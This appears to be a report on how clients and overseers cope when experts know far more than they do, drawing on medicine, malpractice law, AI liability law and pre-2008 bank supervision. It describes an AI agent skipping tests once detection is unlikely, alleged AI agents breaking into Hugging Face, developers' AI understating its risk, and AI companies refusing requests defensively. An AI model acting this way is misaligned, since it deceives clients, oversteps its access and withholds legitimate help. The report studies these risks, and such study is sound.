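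A simple model in the same work gives a reason. An informed patient refuses an operation she doesn't need and thinks worse of the obstetrician for proposing it, while an uninformed patient accepts whatever the obstetrician recommends. The obstetrician cannot tell which kind of patient this is, and puts the chance that she is informed at *p*. Let *z* be how much she needs the operation, *z*\* the level of need above which it is the best treatment for her, and *π* the extra profit from operating. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends the operation whenever

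*z* ≥ *z*\* − *π*(1 − *p*)/(2*p*).

The amount subtracted from *z*\* is the obstetrician's bias. It is zero if the patient is certain to be informed, half of *π* if there is an even chance that she is, and 4.5 times *π* if the chance is one in ten. An ignorant patient is therefore partly protected when the obstetrician can't easily tell her apart from an informed one.

Two other studies of medical professionals found much less benefit from knowledge. *Expert Patients' Use of Avoidable Health Care* (Kakani, Matecna and Chandra, 2025) examined emergency department visits by older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. It compared about 84,000 physicians with lawyers, who have similar incomes, and about 170,000 nurses with the general public. Physicians made 19.8% fewer visits and nurses only 5.1% fewer. This difference seems to come largely from physicians' ability to write their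 own prescriptions, which nurses generally lack, and to have little to do with how much each profession knew. Physicians made 40.0% fewer avoidable visits for the fifth of complaints most likely to lead to a prescription, but only 5.6% fewer for the fifth least likely to. In 2017, 44% of the physicians filled at least one prescription they had written for themselves.

Kakani and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Frakes, Gruber and Jena, which found that physicians, when they are patients themselves, follow medical guidelines on tests and treatments about as often as patients who know less medicine.

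All three findings can be true, because the studies measured different decisions. Medical knowledge helps patients turn down self-interested advice, such as when obstetricians recommend caesareans they profit from. People mostly go to an emergency department on their own initiative, and physicians, unlike nurses, have another way of getting the medicine. Following guidelines depends partly on patients turning up for tests and taking pills. Doctors presumably put these things off like everyone else, and medical knowledge does not do much to change such habits.

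Kakani and colleagues cannot entirely rule out that the complaints most likely to lead to a prescription might also be the ones physicians recognise most easily, which would offer another explanation for their results. But nurses would recognise many of these complaints too, and they did no better on them than on others.

### When a little knowledge makes things worse

Clients who know a little are not always cheated less than clients who know nothing. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2011 model by Hyndman and Ozerturk in which some clients get a rough indication of whether their problem is minor or major before they see the expert. The expert always solves the problem but may charge for a major one when it was minor, and clients can refuse an expensive recommendation. Among clients who value a cure highly, the expert most often cheats those whose indication suggests a major problem,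 less often those with no indication, and least often those whose indication suggests a minor one.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that clients accept an expensive recommendation only if they think it is at least 80% likely to be honest. The expert would gain by cheating more if every client accepted, but would gain nothing if cheating were so common that every client refused. The expert therefore cheats just often enough that an expensive recommendation is 80% likely to be honest. If a client thinks a major problem is as likely as a minor one, the expert can cheat on 25% of minor problems. If the client has read that the problem is 70% likely to be major, an expensive recommendation is easier to believe, and the expert can cheat on 58% of minor problems. If the client puts the chance at 30%, the figure is 11%.

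If the two indications are equally common, the expert cheats exactly as many clients as if clients had no information. The information only shifts the cheating from clients with good news to clients with bad news. This depends on the expert knowing what the client has heard. In a 2016 laboratory test by Schneider and colleagues, experts who could see a client's information did cheat high-risk clients more often, while the experts and low-risk clients gained.

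Knowing about an expert's motives can also backfire. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a 2011 work by Loewenstein and colleagues which suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased and clients less likely to reject it. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which clients did better when they could see an AI expert's aim. But in that experiment, publishing the aim let clients choose an expert with a better one. A client who learns only that an adviser earns a commission may have no better adviser to choose.

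Customers with partial knowledge did badly in a field experiment at German computer shops. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023), mystery shoppers took identical laptops to 119 shops in five cities. The researchers had loosened the memory modules so that the laptops beeped instead of starting, and a repairer only had to push the modules back in. Websites that decode such beeps suggest a memory fault as the most likely cause and a faulty main board as the next most likely. The customer's email to the shop mentioned one of these causes, a price limit that would suit one of them, or neither a cause nor a price limit.

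| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | €38.21 |
| It may be the memory (correct) | €44.85 |
| Please go ahead if it costs under €50 | €47.09 |
| It may be the main board (wrong) | €84.50 |
| Please go ahead if it costs under €200 | €86.86 |

The wrong guess more than doubled the average price, though one bill of €450 contributed a lot to that. Without it the average was €67.10, still about three-quarters more than silent customers paid. Customers who gave the correct guess paid slightly more than silent ones, but the difference could easily be chance. A customer who can't tell whether a guess is right is therefore better off keeping quiet. About a third of the shops given the €50 limit charged more anyway.

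The extra money does not seem to have paid for extra diagnosis. When Kerschbamer and colleagues later surveyed 30 repair shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 said that a wrong guess would add little or no time. Shops claimed unnecessary work in 22% of the cases with a wrong guess or a high limit, compared with 7% of the others. Repairers may have assumed that a customer who mentioned an expensive part already expected a large bill.

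Knowing about the shop helped customers more than knowing about the fault. Shops with many bad online reviews exploited wrong guesses and high limits most. Kerschbamer and colleagues followed this up at 58 Berlin shops with at least three reviews each. Better reviews went with lower prices among the reviews that the review site Yelp classed as reliable, and with higher prices among the rest. Reviewers rarely mentioned prices and wrote mainly about friendliness and whether the computer worked afterwards, which customers can judge without technical knowledge.

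### How far the evidence reaches

Experts tend to exploit clients more when the clients know less, at least when the experts stand to gain and can see what the clients don't know. The evidence covers several trades and countries, and much of it comes from experiments that varied little besides how much the client appeared to know. A profit-seeking AI expert would probably show the same tendency.

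The studies don't establish how quickly treatment worsens as the gap in knowledge widens. Most compare two or three levels of knowledge, and two points fit a straight line, a curve or a sudden drop equally well. The data on births in Texas come closest to a longer series. Compared with mothers who had no medical training, the caesarean rate was about 1 point lower for both nurses and physicians in fields far from childbirth, and about 4 points lower for physicians in relevant fields such as obstetrics or anaesthesia. These estimates are too rough to confirm the pattern they suggest, which is that patients get little protection until they know the relevant field and would lose most of it if they fell slightly behind. The difference between the two groups of physicians was about 3 points, with a standard error of 1.5, and nobody knows how to measure the distance in knowledge between a nurse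 and an obstetrician.

Several of the experiments also varied only how much the client seemed to know. All three men in the Athens taxis had the same satellite logger, but drivers exploited one of them less because they took him for a local. Bluffing like this would probably work less well on an expert far more capable than the client, since a short conversation might reveal exactly what the client didn't know.

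This evidence barely covers undertreatment. Gottschalk and colleagues explain that they could not study it in the same way, because withholding treatment from a patient who needs it would be unethical. There is a hint of it in the births at Californian hospitals that had an incentive to avoid surgery. Among mothers there who were not physicians, the rate of serious tears was 3.4 percentage points higher than among mothers elsewhere, and the rate of haemorrhage was 1.8 points higher. Mothers who were physicians did not have the extra haemorrhages. But the other mothers also avoided many operations, and some may have thought that a fair trade-off.

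The most serious obstacle to extrapolating from these studies to AI is that they all widened the knowledge gap by choosing clients who knew less. With AI, the gap widens because the expert improves, and a patient who knows no obstetrics cannot know less. This could be reassuring, because if a superhuman obstetrician put physician mothers in the same position as everybody else, they would lose their current advantage, but their caesarean rate would rise by only two to four percentage points.

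But mothers who aren't physicians do as well as they do partly because obstetricians work among people who understand obstetrics. Some of the other patients are physicians, and colleagues, insurers and courts can all question an operation. Similarly, the Athens passengers had a regulated tariff and could see whether they had arrived, and the computer shops had to worry about reviews. In California, the hospital's incentives affected the caesarean rate more than twice as much as the mother's medical training did.

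Johnson and Rehavi's formula suggests what could happen if there were no informed people left. When the chance of meeting an informed patient falls from one in two to one in four, the obstetrician's bias rises by *π*. When it falls from one in fifty to one in a hundred, the bias rises by 25 times *π*. As the chance approaches zero, the bias grows without limit, and at zero the obstetrician recommends surgery to everyone. The model leaves out conscience, colleagues and courts, so it doesn't predict what would happen in real hospitals. None of the field studies can test the formula near zero, because in every market they covered, somebody other than the expert could still judge the work.

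## Can judging results afterwards replace judging the work?

A patient who cannot tell whether a surgeon operated well can usually tell whether the pain has gone. If results were enough to judge surgeons by, it would not matter how far their skill exceeded everyone else's. Liability works this way in the market model, where clients can check for free whether their problem is solved, as Li and Ouyang explain in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (2016). Real courts need more than the result, because some patients die after faultless surgery and others recover after careless surgery.

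### How a malpractice claim works

Suppose that a surgeon removing a gallbladder cuts the bile duct by mistake, and the patient needs another operation and loses three months' pay. To win compensation in the United States or England, the patient has to establish four things:

1. The surgeon had a duty of care, which normally follows from having accepted the patient.
2. The surgeon breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in the same situation.
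3. The breach caused the injury, so the patient would probably have escaped it if the surgeon had met the standard.
4. The patient suffered harm, such as pain or lost pay, that a court can express in money.

A judge or jury can settle duty and much of the harm from everyday evidence. They cannot judge without help whether a competent surgeon would have recognised the duct, or whether inflammation had made the mistake hard to avoid. Each side calls an expert witness, usually from the same specialty, who reads the records and testifies about what competent surgeons do and whether doing it would have changed the outcome. When the witnesses disagree, the jury compares their credentials and how each handles hostile questions, which the other side's expert has often helped to write. English courts defer to the profession even more. Since the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor has generally not been negligent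 if a responsible body of doctors would have given the same treatment, unless the judge finds their reasoning illogical.

Lay courts can judge surgeons only because other surgeons can serve as expert witnesses, except when the mistake is one that anyone can recognise. If a surgeon leaves a sponge in the abdomen, for example, a jury may infer negligence without an expert.

This system would work less well for an expert far more capable than any possible witness. Suppose the best human doctors cured 70% of patients with some disease and an AI could cure 95%. If the AI did careless work and cured only 80%, no witness could testify that it had fallen below the standard of care. If it departed from normal practice and the patient died, witnesses could say that no human doctor would have done the same, but not whether the departure was reckless or was the patient's best chance.

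### How well malpractice law works for human doctors

Most negligent injuries never lead to a claim. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984. *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991) reports that medical treatment caused disabling injuries in 3.7% of cases. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the records with the state's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients whose injuries the reviewers blamed on negligence, eight had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, that is 1.5% (margin of error 0% to 3.2%). Statewide there was one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, but most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent. Some of the patients who didn't sue presumably never realised that their treatment, rather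 than their illness, had hurt them. Others may have recovered quickly or failed to find a lawyer who would take a small case.

The system does better with the claims it receives. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers found no error in 37% of the claims. Patients were paid in 73% of cases where an error had injured them and in 28% of cases where they were injured but the reviewers found no error. The chance of payment rose steadily with the strength of the evidence, from 19% when the reviewer saw little or no sign of error, to between 52% and 61% for close calls, to 84% when the reviewer was virtually certain of error. So among human doctors, protection declines gradually as cases become harder to judge. The true relationship may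 be somewhat weaker, because the reviewers could see from the files whether each claim had succeeded.

Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and a third took six years or more. For every dollar that patients received in compensation, lawyers, experts and courts cost another 54 cents. Some of this money pays for finding out what happened. Studdert and colleagues think many of the claims that involved no error came from patients and lawyers who could not tell whether there had been an error until the lawsuit gave them access to information and expert advice.

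Studdert and colleagues also had a second doctor review about a tenth of the files without seeing the first doctor's verdict. They measured agreement using kappa, a scale on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors' agreement on whether an error had caused the injury was 0.80 for surgery, 0.56 for obstetrics and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. Judging a missed diagnosis means deciding what a doctor should have suspected from the information available at the time. Much of what people ask of AI advisers is closer to diagnosis than to surgery, so even equally able witnesses might often disagree about whether the advice was bad.

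It is harder to establish whether the threat of a lawsuit improves care. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied this in the American military, where active-duty service members cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families can, and so can service members treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared service members' care on and off base, and made the same comparison for people who could always sue, to account for other differences between the hospitals. They also followed service members who gained the right to sue when a base hospital closed. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the work, reports that patients who could not sue received about 5% less hospital care and 22% less diagnostic testing, but did not die or return to hospital noticeably more often. The published version, *Defensive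 Medicine* (2019), calls the evidence suggestive. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried than other doctors, and their active-duty patients are healthier than most people.

In childbirth, immunity had the opposite effect. According to *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, doctors whom patients could not sue performed more caesareans and treated mothers more intensively. Liability seems to change what doctors do, but whether they do more or less depends on the kind of care. Doctors may prefer whatever would be easier to defend in court, which means more tests in some specialties and fewer operations in others.

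### The deterrence inequality

Liability can protect people who never sue if it makes experts more careful with everyone. Let *g* be what an agent gains by cheating, *p* the chance that somebody detects the cheating, proves it and collects, and *L* the penalty. An agent who cares only about expected gain cheats when

*g* > *pL*.

The malpractice figures suggest that *pL* can be very small. If 1.5% of negligent injuries lead to a claim, 73% of those claims succeed and a successful claim brings in about $520,000, the expected compensation for a negligent injury is roughly $5,800, about a ninetieth of what a successful claimant receives. Insurers pay most of it. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different decades and the worst-injured patients are probably the most likely to sue. Yet the military doctors changed their behaviour when patients could sue. People may fear the lawsuit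 itself or care about their reputation, which would make them easier to deter than the inequality implies. An AI system that maximised expected gain would not have these concerns unless its training had produced something like them.

Such a system could switch from honest to shoddy work with a single new release. Suppose an AI agent gains £2,000 each time it skips testing on a software job and loses £50,000 if the client finds out and proves it. Skipping the tests pays once the chance of being caught and proven at fault falls below 4%. Suppose also that each new model is better at making untested work look tested, so this chance falls by 30% with every release.

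| Model | Chance of paying the penalty | Expected penalty | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £10,000 | Testing |
| 2 | 14% | £7,000 | Testing |
| 3 | 9.8% | £4,900 | Testing |
| 4 | 6.9% | £3,430 | Testing |
| 5 | 4.8% | £2,400 | Testing |
| 6 | 3.4% | £1,680 | Skipping the tests |

The largest drop in detection, between models 1 and 2, has no effect, but a drop of 1.4 percentage points between models 5 and 6 ends the testing. If the developer released a model every six months and claims took as long as they do in medicine, model 16 would be in use before the typical claim about model 6 was resolved.

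Clients could demand a higher penalty. For model 6, anything above about £60,000 would make testing worthwhile again. But the necessary penalty rises by 43% with each release, so by model 16 it would be about £2.1 million for a shortcut worth £2,000. Eventually it would exceed everything the defendant owned. Raising the penalty further has no effect on such a defendant, whom lawyers call judgment-proof.

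The inequality also assumes that whoever decides to cheat bears the penalty. This is roughly true of a surgeon in private practice. But an AI system owns nothing, so the penalty falls on the company that built or deployed it. The penalty can influence the system only if the company responds by training it differently, checking it more closely or not using it. A company that cannot distinguish the system's honest work from its dishonest work may have only the last option. That could still protect the public, if the company knows how poorly it can tell the two apart and expects to pay for the consequences.

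### Who answers for an AI's mistakes

Courts have so far readily accepted that a company answers for its AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. It also argues that a system's unpredictability does not excuse a company from liability. In negligence law, the defendant only needs to have been able to foresee the kind of harm, and anyone who deploys an unpredictable agent can foresee that it may exceed its instructions.

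California is making a similar argument against OpenAI. The state sued on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

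If the case goes to trial, the court can ask whether people at OpenAI took adequate precautions, without having to decide how well the agents hacked. Human security experts can testify about those precautions. Courts could still judge claims of this kind long after people had lost the ability to assess the AI's own work. The claims would become harder to judge once nobody knew what precautions were adequate for a given system, or once developers relied on AI to design them.

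The penalties could be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer the company misled, the total would be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders to end them.

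The European Union's product liability rules do not rely on any standard of professional care. A claimant must prove the damage, a defect in the product and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A revised directive, in force since 8 December 2024, extends these rules to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date.

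The Council of the EU's text on product liability avoids some of the need for witnesses as able as the AI. It defines a defect by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. This could apply, for instance, when the claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

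Making claims easier to prove may also have side effects. In 2002, China's highest court shifted the burden of proof in medical cases from patients to hospitals. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* reports that some hospitals responded by practicing defensive medicine. AI companies might likewise add warnings and refuse requests to protect themselves from lawsuits, without improving their systems' advice.

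The directive also exempts manufacturers from liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. Where they keep it, people harmed by a flaw in a superhuman AI could be left without compensation if no human could have understood the flaw. They might still be compensated if another AI system could have discovered it and courts counted that as accessible knowledge.

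The directive does not cover many failures by experts. It applies only to death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would not have to compensate customers under the directive for money the agent lost. Bad investment advice and poor legal work, which are typical forms of undertreatment, would mostly fall under contract or negligence law.

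A separate proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice was published on 6 October.

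The break-in at Hugging Face revived the debate over AI liability, partly because it happened during testing, before the models were on sale. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one Green member wanted them to cover development and testing. Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has himself suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

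### What outcome review needs

Outcome review works only when people can see the results and trace their causes, someone can pay for any harm, and money can repair it. How well AI work meets these conditions varies widely by task.

For routine tasks, poor performance could be easier to detect from results with AI than with surgeons. Suppose that 2% of patients normally die after a certain operation and one surgeon's patients die at twice that rate. After 50 operations, about two of that surgeon's patients will have died, but an ordinary surgeon would have at least that many deaths about a quarter of the time. After 1,000 operations, the difference between 20 deaths and 40 is much too large to be explained by chance. A surgeon may need years to perform that many operations, whereas one AI model could handle 1,000 similar cases in a day. Anyone comparing the results would still need to know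 the normal death rate for comparable patients.

Judging by results works badly when the results arrive late or people don't recognise them. The EU's revised rules end a manufacturer's liability ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge, but a flaw in the design of a dam or a pension scheme might take longer than that to surface. A company can also miss a spectacular failure of its own. According to the California complaint's summary of OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. Hugging Face had the skill to notice an intruder, but a superhuman adviser's clients might see no sign that anything had gone wrong.

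Tracing causes becomes harder when many agents contribute to a result. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Agents belonging to different companies may also together cause a harm that none would have caused alone. Good records would help, and the EU's revised rules encourage them by presuming a product defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But even with logs of what a system did, a court that could not follow the reasoning behind it would struggle to say whether a different decision would have prevented the harm.

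Finding someone who can pay is the easiest condition to meet while large companies run the systems and the damage is modest. The EU directive bars national laws from capping compensation, and it lets member states set up funds for victims when a liable company is insolvent. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, so people harmed by such a system might have nobody to sue under the directive. Insurance could cover larger losses, but insurers need to estimate the risk, and a model with abilities no earlier model had gives them little relevant history to use.

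Judging results afterwards is hardest to rely on when the harm cannot be repaired. Death was the injury in 26% of the claims that Studdert and colleagues examined, and payment cannot reverse it. Such a claim can still protect later patients, because the hospital survives and can change its methods. An AI failure could be too large for anyone to learn from it, and might leave no functioning court and nobody to compensate. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

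Liability could then work only by deterring companies, and a company can lose no more than it owns. A company worth £100 billion loses the same amount whether it causes £100 billion of damage or £10 trillion, so the possibility of the greater damage gives it no more financial reason to be careful. Courts can sometimes act in advance, and California has asked for orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. But a judge who issues such an order has to decide whether the precautions are good enough before knowing the outcome, and will need experts who can assess them.

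## What happened when bank regulators could no longer follow the products they supervised?

Bank supervisors have to judge a bank's precautions before anyone knows whether they will work, because a large bank that fails can cause others to fail. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks took on products that were far harder to assess than ordinary loans. Supervisors coped partly by relying on other people's assessments, including the banks' own. This is probably the best-documented case of overseers losing track of what they were overseeing, although economists and politicians still dispute how much that contributed to the crisis.

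### How risky mortgages became safe investments

A bank that lends money for a house can sell the loan. In the simplest arrangement, a company buys thousands of mortgages and sells investors shares in the repayments. Each share is about as risky as the average mortgage. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain how banks made safer investments from the same pool of mortgages. They divided it into ranked slices, called tranches. When borrowers default, the junior slice takes the first losses and the middle slice takes the next. The senior slice loses nothing until the other two are worthless.

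Slices below the top were harder to sell, so banks pooled the middle slices of many mortgage pools and divided this new pool in the same way, which produced more senior slices. These products, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), created new demand for the lower-ranked slices, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Coval and colleagues report that products built from other sliced products grew from 2.6% of CDOs by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

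Few investors examined the mortgages. Most relied on credit rating agencies, which grade investments by how likely they are to pay out. By mid-2007, 37,000 of these products in the United States had the top grade, AAA. Around 60% of such products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

### A small error about correlation

The safety of a senior slice depends on how strongly defaults are correlated, meaning how much more often loans default together than they would by chance. If two loans each have a chance *p* of defaulting and their defaults have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both default is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, this is 1% if defaults are independent and 10% if they always coincide.

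The effect is much larger in a bigger pool. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal mortgages, each with a 10% chance of defaulting over ten years and worth nothing if it does. The junior slice absorbs the first 15 defaults, the middle slice the next five and the senior slice any others. There is a one-in-ten chance of a slump in house prices, which would raise each borrower's chance of default from 8% to 28%. The average is still 10%, and the correlation between any two mortgages is only 0.04, but an analyst wrongly assumes that the defaults are independent.

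| | Analyst's assumption (correlation 0) | Reality (correlation 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defaults | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the middle slice loses money | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Chance that the senior slice loses money | 0.08% | 9.6% |

In the historical default rates that Coval and colleagues list, a 0.08% chance of loss over ten years corresponds to an AAA rating, and a 9.6% chance corresponds to a junk rating.

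The senior slice would usually lose only about a tenth of its value in a slump, but the middle slice would almost certainly be worthless. A national slump would therefore wipe out nearly all the middle slices of 100 such pools at once. If a CDO were made from those middle slices, even its supposedly safe senior slice would have a one-in-ten chance of losing almost everything. If the defaults were independent, that senior slice would practically never lose money.

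Coval and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. The middle slice of the second-round product qualified for AAA when the correlation within each pool was 0.20, but fell to a B grade, well into junk, when the correlation was 0.40. Raising each bond's chance of default from 5% to 10% halved the slice's expected payout. The senior slices from the first round held up much better.

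The rating agencies had little history for estimating either number. Lending to subprime borrowers, whose credit records were poor, had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Many pools also contained loans from the same areas and years, which made them more likely to default together.

When house prices fell, the rating agencies cut their ratings. In 2007 Moody's, one of the three main agencies, downgraded 31% of the slices it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Of 30 such AAA slices that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 were eventually downgraded to junk. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech counts more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities across the whole crisis.

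Ospina and Uhlig found, however, that AAA securities made directly from mortgages had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013, and they argue that wrong ratings on these securities were not a major cause of the crisis. In the simulation, too, the first round of slicing was fairly robust and the second was not. The agencies' method seems to have worked tolerably well on the simpler product and failed when banks applied it again to the resulting securities.

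### Letting banks measure their own risk

A supervisor's main protection against a bank's mistakes is the bank's capital. This is funding from owners instead of lenders, and it absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, sets international standards for how much capital banks need. Its first standard sorted assets into a few broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement. This was crude, because a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for a loan to a shaky one. The next standard, Basel II, let large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models, once a supervisor had approved those models.

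In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied what German banks did with this freedom after 2007. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the capital charge depended on a bank's own estimates for some of its loans but not for others. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks that had lent to the same company. Both had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one of them would need less capital if its estimate was low.

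The bank that stood to gain gave an estimate 22% to 29% lower, enough to cut the capital charge on a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. Using actual default rates for all the loans under the banks' own models would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The understatement was greatest at banks short of capital and under the version of the rules that gave banks the most discretion.

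An honest mistake would not explain why banks understated risk more where doing so paid more. The banks also charged interest that matched the true risk of these loans better than their reports did, which suggests that somebody at the banks knew the reported risk was too low. But Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks had lowered their old estimates when the new rules arrived. The understatement was worst for loans made afterwards. The models themselves may therefore have become less accurate once they determined how much capital a bank needed, in which case a supervisor looking for falsified numbers might have found none.

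American banks seem to have done something similar with their trading risks. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that underreporting rose by 50% after a rule change meant to capture those risks better. Banks that had underreported more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that would require them to hold more capital.

Both studies show what happens when an overseer without independent risk estimates bases its requirements on the estimates of the party it supervises. They don't show that banks' models caused the crisis, since the German data begin in 2007. An AI regulator that imposed lighter safeguards on systems rated low-risk by their developers would likewise give developers an incentive to understate risk. If a developer used its AI system to produce the rating, the system might have that incentive too.

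### Three monitors for Bear Stearns

In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, started a voluntary programme to supervise investment banks. Banks that joined could calculate their capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formula, and in return the SEC could examine the whole group instead of only its brokerage arm. Banks also had reason to join because new EU rules would have restricted American firms that had no supervisor for the whole group. The SEC directly supervised five banks, with seven inspectors in total and three monitors reviewing each firm.

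Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, collapsed within a week in March 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reports that the bank had met the programme's capital requirement throughout, including that week. The bank needed capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safe assets for less than risky ones. But its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, so equity was about 3% of the unweighted total. If equity was its only capital, it could meet the 10% requirement only if each dollar of assets counted, on average, as about 30 cents or less. The programme set no limit on the unweighted ratio.

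Bear Stearns also had far more cash and easily sold assets than the SEC required, about $21 billion in early March 2008 against a minimum of $5 billion. The SEC tested whether a firm could survive for a year without unsecured loans. It assumed that firms could still borrow against good collateral, but that month lenders stopped accepting it. Bear Stearns's own 60-day test was more realistic because it did not assume that secured loans would be available, and from late 2006 the firm had tried to get lenders to commit to them in advance.

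Before the bank joined the programme, the SEC's staff knew that its mortgage holdings were growing and had exceeded its internal limits. They knew that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that the people checking the models sat at the same desk as the traders who used them. In 2006 they looked into trouble at a subsidiary and identified risks that the Inspector General's adviser considered precisely those that became the subprime crisis a year later. But they did not make the bank reduce its holdings, and they did not discuss in their internal records the worst case, in which mortgages lost their value and nobody would buy them.

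The Inspector General does not say that better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns. The division responsible replied that the whole industry had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. But the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme the day after the audit. He said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work," according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

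The Inspector General hired a finance professor, Albert Kyle, to assess the bank's models using the supervisors' own files. This remedy was possible because people outside the banks could understand what had happened, at least with hindsight.

### Ratings as a substitute for judgement

Regulators also wrote credit ratings into their rules. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that some investors had to use ratings and that some capital standards depended on them. A bank could therefore hold less capital against a security because an agency had rated it AAA, and the supervisor did not have to assess the security itself.

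A credit rating is like a second opinion, but the seller pays for it. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. The Commission blames the failures at Moody's on flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share and a lack of resources.

Even a rating agency with no conflict of interest would have been poorly prepared by its experience to rate CDOs. An analyst rating one company's bond can mostly ignore whether other companies will fail at the same time, but an analyst rating a CDO needs to know above all whether the assets in it will default together. Supervisors kept treating AAA as if it meant the same for both, so they relied on the agencies to rate CDOs even though that was where the agencies' record gave them the least reason to.

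### Flaws that buyers cannot find

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a kind of fraud that better data and more staff would not stop. In the paper's model, a seller holds loans of many classes, such as loans to people in one state with similar credit scores. Some classes are lemons, in which every loan will default. Buyers have an accurate idea of how common lemons are, but only the seller knows which classes are lemons.

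The seller uses the loans to build many products. Suppose each contains 100 loans and pays out unless more than 60 of them default. A good loan in this model has an even chance of defaulting, so a product containing only good loans fails about 1.8% of the time. Replacing ten of the loans with lemons raises that to about 12%. An honest seller would spread the lemons at random, which would do little damage to any one product, but a dishonest seller can concentrate them in a few products and sell those at the same price as the rest.

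Buyers can see exactly which loans went into every product. In principle, they could check every possible set of lemon classes to see whether one turns up suspiciously often in some group of products. But if 20 classes out of 100 were lemons, there would be about 5 × 10²⁰ sets to check, and a computer checking a billion a second would take about 17,000 years. Computer scientists know faster methods but believe that none would be fast enough in a large market. This is unproven, and a better algorithm could show it to be false.

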